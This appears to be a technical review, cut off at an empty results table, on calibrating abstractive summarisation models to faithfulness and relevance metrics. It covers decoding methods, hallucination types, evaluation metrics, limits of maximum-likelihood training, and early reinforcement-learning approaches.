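# Calibrating summarisation models to faithfulness and other non-differentiable metrics with offline contrast sets

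## Faithfulness, relevance and the metrics that score them

Automatic summarisation systems produce a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one. Extractive systems copy sentences from the document, while abstractive systems write new ones, which lets them compress and rephrase but also state things the document does not support. Developers usually build an abstractive system by taking a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language and fine-tuning it (training it further) on pairs of a document, called the source, and a human-written summary, called the reference. Fine-tuning raises the probability that the network assigns to the reference, but it does not score the network's own summaries for accuracy or coverage.

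Calibration is a remedy that researchers developed mainly from 2021 onwards. They generate summaries, called candidates, in advance, score them with automatic metrics, and train the model again so that it assigns higher probability to those with better scores. Its effectiveness depends heavily on what the metrics measure.

### How a model writes a summary

A summarisation model writes from left to right, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source $x$ and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole summary $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of these step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

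$$\log p_\theta(y|x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t|y_{<t},x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so longer summaries get lower totals even when their tokens are just as probable. Twenty tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5 total −10, and forty such tokens total −20. To compare summaries of different lengths, researchers divide the total by the length, or by a power of it, and call the result the length-normalised log-likelihood.

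A decoding strategy turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it can miss a more probable sequence. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "mortality" 0.4, and the best second word has a probability of 0.4 after "the" but 0.9 after "mortality". Greedy decoding chooses "the" and ends with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, while starting with "mortality" would have given 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search avoids this mistake by keeping the $k$ most probable partial summaries at each step. It also produces $k$ finished summaries, though they tend to be nearly identical. Diverse beam search splits the beams into groups and, when a later group chooses its next token, subtracts a penalty from the scores of tokens that earlier groups chose at the same step. Sampling draws each token at random from the model's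 distribution, which a "temperature" setting first flattens or sharpens.

The choice of decoding method affects a summary's accuracy. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) compares several ways of decoding the same models on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, using AlignScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness. For BART, a model of 406 million parameters, the best beam scored 61.9, greedy decoding 58.9 and a random sample 19.2. The order was the same for a LLaMA model of 3 billion parameters, with smaller gaps (86.1, 83.6 and 67.3). A single model can therefore supply both better and worse candidate summaries of the same source.

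### Faithfulness and relevance

A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in the summary. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination as any span of a summary that lacks this support, excluding paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document. It separates intrinsic hallucinations, which wrongly combine material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material absent from it. In one example, the source is an article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One model wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", an intrinsic error because it wrongly joined a name and an office from the article. Another model called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith, an extrinsic error because the article contains no Nigel.

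The distinction between the two types is not always clear. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines an intrinsic error as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic error as one that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Maynez and colleagues also count "Former London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith" as intrinsic because the article does not confirm it, but under the survey's definitions it could be either type. Human annotators also have difficulty telling the types apart. In a study cited by the survey, three annotators reached an agreement of 0.58 on whether a summary was faithful but only 0.39 on the type of error, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

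Faithfulness also differs from truth. The human-written reference for the Goldsmith article gives the year of the election as 2016, which is correct but does not appear in the article, so strictly it is an extrinsic error. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions when they are true and improve the summary, whereas *MQAG* (2023), which proposes a metric for consistency with the source, disregards outside facts even when they are valid. The strict rule is easier to defend if most additions are false, and Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were. Li and colleagues report that more than half of hallucinated entities were factual, but their figure covers only named entities, which may explain part of the gap. From here on, faithfulness has the strict sense.

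A summary is relevant if it covers what matters. The human raters for *SummEval* (2020), a collection of judgements on machine-written news summaries, had to consider whether a summary contained all and only the important points. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives language models that act as judges nearly the same definition and tells them to penalise redundancy and excess. Automatic metrics need a more concrete criterion than importance, so they usually rely on a human-written reference. *Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (2021) explicitly treats a piece of information as important if a reference mentions it. A summary therefore loses marks for including an important point that the reference omits, and gains them for repeating an unsupported claim that the reference contains.

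### How the metrics compute a score

ROUGE, the standard measure of relevance, compares the words in a candidate summary with those in a reference. ROUGE-1 counts the single words they share, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of adjacent words. Dividing the count by the size of the candidate gives precision, and dividing it by the size of the reference gives recall. Papers usually report F1, the harmonic mean of the two. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

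Suppose the reference is "the drug reduced deaths by 12%" and the source supports it. The two candidates below also have six words each, so each candidate's precision, recall and F1 are equal.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the drug raised deaths by 12% | 5/6 (0.83) | 3/5 (0.60) | 5/6 (0.83) |
| mortality fell 12% with the drug | 3/6 (0.50) | 1/5 (0.20) | 2/6 (0.33) |

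The first candidate reverses the finding but scores higher on every ROUGE variant than the second, which is faithful but shares only "the", "drug" and "12%" with the reference. In larger samples, word-overlap metrics also correlate only weakly with human judgements of faithfulness. Li and colleagues list correlations of 0.14 for ROUGE-1 and 0.12 for ROUGE-2.

BERTScore replaces exact matches with similarity of meaning. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, pass both texts through BERT, a network that represents each token as a vector depending on its context. They pair every token with its most similar counterpart in the other text and average the similarities. With vectors scaled to length 1, recall against a reference $r$ is

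$$R_{\mathrm{BERT}}=\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{r_i\in r}\max_{y_j\in y} r_i^{\top}y_j$$

Precision instead matches the candidate's tokens to the reference's, and F1 combines precision and recall. BERTScore handles paraphrase better than older overlap metrics. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for the reference "people like foreign cars", those metrics rank "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". In the drug example, BERTScore can match "mortality" with "deaths". The reversed finding is harder to catch, because "raised" and "reduced" occur in much the same contexts and may well have similar vectors, and the other five words still match exactly. Raw scores also fall within a narrow range, so a gap of one or two points can be meaningful. To measure faithfulness, researchers can replace the reference with the source.

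BARTScore treats evaluation as a prediction problem. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, ask how probable one text is given another, according to a separate pretrained model. They write the score as a weighted sum of token log-probabilities with equal weights; *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) spells it out as an average:

$$\mathrm{BARTScore}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\phi(y_t|y_{<t},x)$$

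This is the length-normalised log-likelihood again, except that the parameters $\phi$ belong to the scorer and not to the model that wrote the summary. The direction of prediction decides what the number means. Predicting the candidate from the source measures faithfulness, and predicting between candidate and reference measures overlap in content. (Yuan and colleagues use "relevance" for consistency with the source, and rename the SummEval quality "informativeness".)

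BARTScores are negative, and closer to zero is better. Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, report −2.92 for one model's summaries of hospital records and −6.29 for the same kind of model on chemistry papers. These correspond to typical token probabilities of about 5.4% and 0.2%. Adams and colleagues point to the scorer's training on biomedical papers to explain the gap, and do not conclude that the chemistry summaries are far less faithful. The scorer's training cannot fully explain the gap, since hospital records are not biomedical papers either and yet score best, but it is a good reason not to compare BARTScores across fields.

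Entailment-based checks use a model for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The source is the premise and the summary the hypothesis, and the score is the probability of "implies". Most such models learned from pairs of single sentences and do badly with a whole document as premise. One fix, which Li and colleagues describe, is to compute an entailment score $E(a_i,b_j)$ for every source sentence $a_i$ with each of the $n$ summary sentences $b_j$, keep the best match for each summary sentence, and average:

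$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}E(a_i,b_j)$$

A summary whose two sentences have best-match scores of 0.9 and 0.2 gets the average, 0.55. A sentence that correctly combines facts from two distant paragraphs may score poorly, because no single source sentence implies it. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) keeps the grid of sentence scores but trains a small network to aggregate it. On six datasets of consistent and inconsistent summaries, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, where guessing gives 50%. This was five points better than earlier work but still far from reliable. Maynez and colleagues had already found that entailment correlates more strongly with human judgements of faithfulness than ROUGE or BERTScore does.

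Question-answering checks assume that a question should get similar answers from a summary and its source if the two are consistent, as Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) explain in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. The procedure picks out key phrases in the summary, generates a question for each with that phrase as the answer, has a second model answer the questions from the source, and measures how much the answers overlap. It easily catches a wrong number. If the summary says 21% and the source 12%, the answers to "By how much did the drug reduce deaths?" disagree. But it can miss a wrong verb, because a question about "12%" may get the answer "12%" whether deaths rose or fell. The method also shows a human reader which phrase failed. However, it requires a lot of computation, as *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*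 (2021) notes, and Ye and colleagues left it out of their training partly for that reason.

Several of the faithfulness scores also favour extractive summaries, those that copy much of their wording from the source.

### Why the scores give no gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each parameter would change some objective and adjusts the parameters accordingly. The log-probability of a fixed text suits this well because, unlike a metric score of generated text, it changes smoothly with the parameters.

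Suppose the model has written "the drug" and gives "raised" a probability of 0.52 and "reduced", the word in the reference, 0.48. Greedy decoding picks "raised" and then completes the sentence as in the reference, so the output's ROUGE-1 is 5/6. A small update moves the probabilities to 0.51 and 0.49. The output and its score stay the same, so the derivative is zero even though the update was an improvement. Once "reduced" becomes more probable than "raised", the output changes and the score jumps from 5/6 to 1, and the derivative does not exist at that jump.

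Gradients cannot pass from a neural scorer back to the summariser, because the scorer receives a finished string of words and choosing each word is a discrete step. This holds even though BERTScore is a smooth function of its token vectors, and BARTScore or an entailment score could be differentiated with respect to theirs. Question-answering checks add further discrete steps because they generate text before computing a score. The average score over many sampled summaries does have a gradient, which reinforcement learning can estimate, though this takes extra computation.

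Calibration uses the metric only to rank or label existing texts. Training then differentiates the model's own computations on those texts, such as the log-probabilities it assigns them, so the metric itself doesn't need to be differentiable.

### What calibration means, and how it proceeds

In statistics and most of machine learning, a model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the statements to which it gives 80% probability are true. The summarisation literature uses the word for a match between a model and a metric. Adams and colleagues call a model poorly calibrated when its probabilities do not follow the quality scores of its summaries, and calibration is the extra training that corrects this. For ranking, only the order has to agree. If a model gives three candidates length-normalised log-likelihoods of −0.4, −0.6 and −0.9, it is perfectly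 calibrated in this sense when the metric puts them in the same order, even if the probabilities do not match the chance that each candidate is true.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on sources and their references.
2. Generate a pool of candidates for each training source, by decoding from the fine-tuned model or by altering the reference, for instance by swapping a number or paraphrasing a sentence.
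3. Score the candidates with one or more metrics. A deliberately corrupted reference can count as a bad example without a score.
4. Select the few candidates that the model will see together. This is the contrast set, which may be a ranking from best to worst or a split into positives and negatives.
5. Train the model again, so that it separates the better candidates from the worse, usually while it continues to learn from the reference.

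Step 4 exists partly because memory was limited. Adams and colleagues built pools of 20 candidates per source for relevance and 66 for faithfulness, but their 40-gigabyte processor could hold only four long summaries at a time.

The method is offline, meaning that steps 2 and 3 happen once, before the second round of training, and the candidates stay fixed while the model changes. Each candidate needs scoring only once, so slow metrics become practical. But the contrast sets show the mistakes the model made after fine-tuning, and it may start to make different ones during calibration.

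## What maximum-likelihood training leaves undecided (2015–2022)

Fine-tuning on references, the first of these steps, usually means maximum-likelihood training (MLE). For a source $x$ and a reference $y^*$ of $T$ tokens, the developer adjusts the parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLE}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y^*_t|y^*_{<t},x)$$

The maximum-likelihood loss is the negative log-probability of the reference, so it reaches zero only if the model gives the reference a probability of 1. When that probability is lower, the loss does not depend on how the model divides the rest among other texts. The loss also rewards the model for reproducing faults in the references, and it measures only predictions that follow a human-written prefix.

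### Probability outside the reference

If a model gives the reference summary a probability of 0.6, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, whether the other 0.4 goes to a faithful paraphrase or to a summary that reverses the finding. Training still influences how the model divides that 0.4, because the same parameters serve every example, and a model trained on thousands of summaries that agree with their sources will carry some of that agreement over to new summaries. But training never compares two imperfect summaries of one source. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* that the model can rely only on its ability to generalise to tell them apart.

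Label smoothing, a common modification of the loss, does not fill this gap. It lowers the target probability for the reference token from 1 to $1-\beta$ and shares $\beta$ equally among all other tokens in the vocabulary. If the reference continues "the drug" with "reduced", $\beta$ is 0.1 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, then "cut" and "raised" both get a target of about 0.000002, even though only "raised" reverses the meaning.

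Zhao and colleagues note that a model trained on many summaries of each source would learn suitable probabilities from their relative frequencies, but most datasets have only one summary per source. Even with many, the model would learn how often people write a given summary, which is not quite the same as how good it is. Adding more sources with one reference each improves generalisation but still provides no direct comparison between summaries of the same source.

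Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, tested whether a summariser trained by maximum likelihood assigns higher probability to better summaries. They used BART fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles whose highlights serve as references. For each article they generated several candidates and kept the best and the worst by ROUGE, which averaged 53.99 and 33.48 ROUGE-1. BART gave the better one the higher probability only 54.80% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Their proposed ranking loss raised this to 79.63%. They also ranked 16 candidates per article by BART's length-normalised log-likelihood and by ROUGE-1. The average rank correlation was 0.047, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. On candidates from PEGASUS, another pretrained summariser, it was 0.12.

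The correlation is probably weak partly because of how it was tested. Beam search has already discarded most of the candidates to which BART assigns low probability, and correlations within a narrow range tend to be low. ROUGE against a single reference is also a noisy measure of quality. Still, decoding has to choose among these high-probability candidates, so ranking them almost at random makes the final summaries worse.

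The damage shows when the search becomes more thorough. A wider beam should find more probable summaries, which would be an advantage if probability followed quality. For BART it was the reverse:

| Beam width | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 44.29 | 43.83 | 43.53 | 43.06 | 42.79 |

Developers usually work around the problem by choosing the beam width on held-out data, normalising for length and blocking repeated phrases. Zhao and colleagues regard these as heuristics that compensate for poorly calibrated probabilities.

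### Faults in the references

The second gap appears when one looks at many sources together. If 30% of the references for some kind of article add an unsupported detail, such as a day of the week, and nothing in the articles indicates which ones do, a model that adds the detail with probability $q$ has an average loss on that choice of

$$-0.3\ln q-0.7\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q=0.3$, where it is 0.61. A model that adds the detail only 5% of the time is more faithful but has a higher loss, 0.93. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of 30% more precise. The output also depends on decoding. Sampling would add the detail to 30% of summaries, whereas a search for the most probable text may omit details that appear in a minority of training summaries and will tend to include those that appear in a majority.

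CNN/DailyMail contains a fairly harmless example. Liu and colleagues found the phrase "click here", which points to a web link, in 331 of the 11,490 test references. Only 103 of the sources contain it, so at least 228 references have it without support. BART learned the pattern in training and wrote the phrase in 96 of its test summaries (0.8%, compared with 2.9% of the references). One would expect this lower rate if beam search suppresses rare patterns, but Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

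Most XSum references contain information that the source article does not support. The references are the introductory sentences of BBC articles, and journalists often put facts there that the rest of the article does not repeat. Maynez and colleagues drew 500 test articles at random and asked three trained annotators to mark unsupported spans in the references and in summaries from four models. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word.

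| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy source words | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| Transformer with pretraining | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| BBC journalists (references) | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

The extrinsic errors fit the idea that models imitate their training data, since the models added unsupported material almost as often as the journalists did. The journalists presumably knew what they were adding, but most of the models' additions were false because training had taught them to supply background without giving them the knowledge to do so accurately.

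Intrinsic errors are harder to blame on the references, because every model misrepresented the source more than twice as often as the journalists did. Maynez and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor understanding of the document as a whole. The pretrained transformer made somewhat fewer of these errors than the other transformer, so part of the problem lies in the model rather than in the data or the loss.

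A comparison between datasets also suggests that a model's errors depend on the reference summaries it is trained on. In the human annotations for *FEQA* (2020), which proposes checking faithfulness by question answering, models trained on CNN/DailyMail were significantly more faithful than models trained on XSum. Two of the models made faithfulness errors in more than half of their XSum sentences. However, XSum also requires much more rewriting, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of that difficulty from the effect of reference quality.

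The models do not inherit every property of their references, however. Fu, Xiong and Dong (2022), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization*, scored the novelty of summaries by the word sequences that do not occur in the source. On CNN/DailyMail, the references scored 78.02 and a small version of BART, trained by maximum likelihood, scored 14.07. This is probably because many equally good new phrasings split the probability between them, whereas the source offers one ready-made wording. So a model can copy its source far more than its references do and still learn from them to include some claims the source does not support.

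### Removing bad references

If the data are at fault, cleaning them is an alternative to calibration. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, tried this with Gigaword, a dataset for writing headlines from news text. They read 300 headlines and judged that 35% required facts missing from the text. One, about a Microsoft software release, gives the day as Thursday although the text mentions no day. An ordinary model had an average loss of 34.3 on the unsupported headlines and 20.5 on the supported ones. Over 80% of headlines with a loss above 40 contained an unsupported fact.

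The loss has no upper limit, so a few references to which the model assigns very low probability can strongly affect the parameters. Kang and Hashimoto illustrate this with a bell curve fitted to two clusters of points, one valid and one not. The curve that minimises log loss peaks between the clusters, at a value that hardly ever occurs in the data. Using a better decoding method after training cannot repair such a model.

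Their remedy, loss truncation, removes the examples with the highest loss during training:

1. Train on all the data in the usual way, until a high loss is a useful sign of a bad reference.
2. Estimate from the last 10,000 examples the loss above which a fraction $c$ of the data lies.
3. Continue training, but set the loss of every example above that threshold to zero.

Kang and Hashimoto set $c$ to 0.6, so their method drops 60 of every 100 headlines. Only about 35 in 100 are faulty, so at least 25 of the dropped headlines are supported. The model has learned from these during the first stage, but the second stage favours headlines that are easy to predict.

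When Kang and Hashimoto sampled directly from both models, truncation raised a quality score based on human judgements from 0.58 to 0.70 but lowered a measure of diversity from 0.98 to 0.88. To test factual accuracy, they added a second filter, which generates a batch of headlines and picks one at random from the tenth with the lowest loss. Crowd workers then rated how much of the information in each headline was in the article. The filtered headlines averaged 3.79, against 3.51 for beam search on the ordinary model and 3.63 for the human-written headlines. A model can score higher than the human-written headlines because a third of them contain unsupported facts. The crowd workers did not rate headlines from the ordinary model with the second filter, so it is unclear how much of the 0.28 gain over beam search comes from truncation.

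References can also be cleaned by rewriting them. In *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, Adams (2024) found that only 41% of reference sentences passed two tests of support, and used both revised references and calibration.

These results weaken the argument that preventing unfaithful summaries requires a new training objective, because better data prevent some of them. The first gap remains because a clean dataset with one reference per source still doesn't show how to rank the alternative summaries. Clean references would also leave the intrinsic errors that models make far more often than journalists do.

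There is some direct evidence that choosing among existing outputs can also help, without any change to the references. For each XSum article, Maynez and colleagues picked whichever of their four models' summaries an entailment model rated most likely to follow from the source. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the best single model. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.42 to 35.93, partly because three of the four models already had much lower ROUGE scores.

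### Exposure bias

During training, the model predicts each token from a prefix of the reference. When it writes a summary, it predicts from its own prefix, which may contain a mistake. If it wrongly writes "the drug raised", it must continue from a prefix that does not appear in the reference. Since about 2015, researchers have called this mismatch exposure bias. Enough data would in principle remove it, because a model that matched the distribution of references exactly would also produce prefixes like theirs. With any realistic amount of data, some mismatch remains, and researchers disagree about how much harm it does.

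Some of the best evidence of harm comes from translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English models on medical text and tested them on medical text and four other kinds, including law and film subtitles. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source, such as "Do not pass it" for "Wir haben ihn gefunden" (we found him). The models hallucinated in 1–2% of translations of medical text and 33–35% of the rest.

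They also compared the probabilities that a model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. Outside the medical domain, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that the two were about equally probable, which suggests that the model was relying on its own prefix and making little use of the source. A wrong start would therefore do little to lower the probability of the tokens that follow. This would also explain why wider beams do harm, since a bad start is more likely to survive in a wide beam. In one of their models, the hallucination rate rose from 27% with greedy decoding to 39% with a beam of 50.

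Wang and Sennrich then continued training with minimum risk training, which samples translations from the model and lowers their expected error. Hallucinations outside the medical domain fell from 35% to 29% in one model and from 33% to 26% in another. This does not isolate exposure bias, because the model learns both from its own prefixes and from a score of whole translations. A more specific test would keep the likelihood loss and change only the prefixes. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes a simple way to do that, by replacing 10% of the tokens with random ones during training.

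Work on language generation more broadly is divided. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that the mismatch caused a limited loss of quality, which did not grow with the length of the prefix. The models seemed able to recover from their mistakes. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, concluded instead that errors accumulate and make the text worse. They also argue that perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's fit, misses this accumulation. Perplexity is calculated from the average loss per token on human-written text, so it doesn't measure how well a model continues text it has generated itself.

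The evidence for summarisation is thinner. Liu and colleagues compared BART's confidence in the tokens of its own CNN/DailyMail summaries with how often those tokens were correct when judged against the reference. Average confidence was 0.74 and accuracy was 0.37. For PEGASUS on XSum, whose summaries are one sentence long, the figures were 0.70 and 0.47. These results suggest that shorter summaries suffer less from exposure bias, but the model and dataset also differ, and both accuracy figures count good paraphrases as errors. Exposure bias is probably a real but variable cause of unfaithful summaries, and most serious when documents differ from the training data. The case for calibration does not depend on exposure bias, because the first gap alone could leave a model unable to rank its own outputs.

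### Whether theorems on hallucination apply to summaries

More recent theoretical work asks whether likelihood training would produce errors even with perfect data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that it would, by relating writing to an easier task, judging whether a given response is valid. They turn a language model into a judge by calling a response valid if its probability exceeds a threshold, and test the judge on an equal mix of valid training responses and random errors. For a prompt $c$ with valid responses $V_c$ and erroneous ones $E_c$, their first theorem is

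$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{\max_c|V_c|}{\min_c|E_c|}-\delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the judge's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration in the statistical sense by comparing how much probability the model and the training data place on responses above the threshold. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time and the other terms are negligible, at least 20% of what the model writes is wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that likelihood training tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would reduce the loss.

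The theorem allows any prompt, so it formally covers one that contains a document to summarise, but the bound may not be useful there. The fraction in the middle is tiny for a question about a birthday, which has two valid responses (the date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, whereas a document has a great many valid summaries. The fraction also divides the largest number of valid responses for any prompt by the smallest number of errors for any prompt, so with sources of very different lengths it could exceed 1, which would make the bound vacuous. The theorem also assumes that every training response is valid, which is false for XSum if valid means faithful. Kalai and colleagues expect faulty data to cause even more errors but don't treat that case formally.

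Their best-known result applies only partly to summaries. It concerns arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, and it implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by two of the same authors, had already reached a similar bound without prompts. A summariser seldom needs to recall such facts, because the source supplies them and copying from a source is a pattern that a model can learn. But the argument fits extrinsic errors. When a model adds a first name that the article never gives, as in "Nigel Goldsmith", it is guessing an arbitrary fact that it could safely have left out. References that regularly add such details have trained it to guess.

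Intrinsic errors fall under two other causes that Kalai and colleagues discuss: poor models and prompts unlike the training data. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably. A model can therefore misread a source that is in its input, but a better model can reduce such errors.

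Two papers extend the theory for facts that a model must learn from its training data. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) proves that a model with limited memory for random facts does best under log loss by giving some false statements the same confidence as true ones. No confidence threshold can then remove the false statements and keep the true ones. *Innovation* (2026) derives a hallucination rate proportional to how far a model generalises beyond what it has seen, and argues that a larger corpus need not reduce this rate to zero. Both results apply more to invented background details than to misreadings of the source.

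These results do not make unfaithful summaries inevitable. Kalai and colleagues stress that their bound holds for models after likelihood training but before any further training, and that an error-free model must have a large $\delta$. Further training on a faithfulness score could therefore reduce errors below the bound for a well-calibrated model, though the model's confidence might then match its accuracy less closely.

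## Early attempts to train on the score itself (2015–2020)

From about 2015, researchers tried to close these gaps by training models on scores of their own complete outputs. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions, does this by using samples to estimate the gradient of the average score.

### A gradient for the average score

Let $r(y)$ be the reward for a summary $y$, for example its ROUGE score. The average reward over all the summaries a model could write for a source $x$ is

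$$J(\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y|x)\,r(y)$$

The parameters $\theta$ change how probable each summary is, but not the score of any particular summary. Differentiation therefore applies only to the probabilities. Since $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$,

$$\nabla J=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y|x)=\sum_y p_\theta(y|x)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

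Because the last expression is an average over summaries drawn from the model, a developer can estimate it by sampling a summary, scoring it, and multiplying the gradient of its log-probability by the score. This procedure, called REINFORCE, is the simplest policy-gradient method ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that acts).

In the earlier example, the model gave "raised" a probability of 0.52 and "reduced" 0.48, and the completed summaries had ROUGE-1 scores of 5/6 and 1. The average score is 0.52 × 5/6 + 0.48 × 1 = 0.9133. If the probabilities move to 0.51 and 0.49, the average rises to 0.9150, but greedy decoding would still choose "raised" and the summary would still score 5/6.

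### Reducing the noise with a baseline

Estimates from a single sample are very noisy. Suppose the model has only one parameter, the log-odds of "reduced" against "raised". The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.52 if the model samples "reduced" and −0.48 if it samples "raised". The table shows the updates weighted first by the plain score and then by the score minus 5/6.

| Sampled word | Probability | Weight: score | Weight: score − 5/6 |
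|---|---|---|---|
| reduced | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.087 |
| raised | 0.52 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Average update | | 0.042 | 0.042 |

With the plain score, each update is about ten times the size of the average, and the two point in opposite directions. Subtracting 5/6 removes most of this noise without changing the average. The same holds for any number $b$, called a baseline, that does not depend on the sampled summary, because probabilities always sum to 1:

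$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x)\big]=b\,\nabla\sum_y p_\theta(y|x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

Earlier systems often trained a second network to predict a suitable baseline. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, used the score of the model's own greedy output instead, which is where the 5/6 in the table comes from. If $\hat y$ is the greedy output and $y^s$ the sample, the loss is

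$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}=\big(r(\hat y)-r(y^s)\big)\log p_\theta(y^s|x)$$

Minimising this loss raises the probability of samples that score higher than the greedy output and lowers the probability of those that score lower. On a standard set of images, this training raised CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, from 90.9 to 106.3. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) replaced the greedy baseline with a different one and reported better results with no extra computation.

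The loss still gives every token in a sample the same weight. If "the drug raised deaths by 12%" scores below the greedy output, training lowers the probability of all six words, although only one is wrong. Rennie and colleagues also tried a separate baseline for each word, calculated by completing the partial caption with greedy decoding, but it brought no significant further gain.

### Minimum risk training

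Instead of weighting one sample at a time, minimum risk training compares several outputs for the same source. It was already common in older translation systems when Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted it to neural networks. For each source, they put the reference translation in a set $S$, added up to 100 samples from the current model, and removed duplicates. They then minimised the expected cost over the set:

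$$\tilde R(\theta)=\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,\Delta(y,y^*),\qquad Q(y)=\frac{p_\theta(y|x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'\in S}p_\theta(y'|x)^\alpha}$$

The cost $\Delta$ can be the negative of any metric, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply $Q$ concentrates on the most probable outputs. In an example from Shen and colleagues, three candidates have costs of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. The risk falls to −0.83 if the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2.

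Differentiating the formula gives

$$\nabla\tilde R=\alpha\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\big(\Delta(y,y^*)-\tilde R\big)\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x)$$

so the average cost of the set acts as the baseline. The loss depends only on the relative probabilities within the set, and halving all of them would leave it unchanged. It therefore provides the comparison between imperfect outputs that maximum-likelihood training lacks. Shen and colleagues reported significant improvements over maximum likelihood in three language pairs, and Wang and Sennrich later used the method to reduce hallucinations. However, the model has to generate new samples throughout training.

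### Training on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, applied the self-critical loss to summaries. They first trained a recurrent network on CNN/DailyMail by maximum likelihood, then continued either with the self-critical loss alone, using ROUGE-L as the reward, or with a mixture of the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mixed}}=\gamma\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}+(1-\gamma)\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLE}}$$

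They also asked crowd workers to rate summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance, with five people rating each summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
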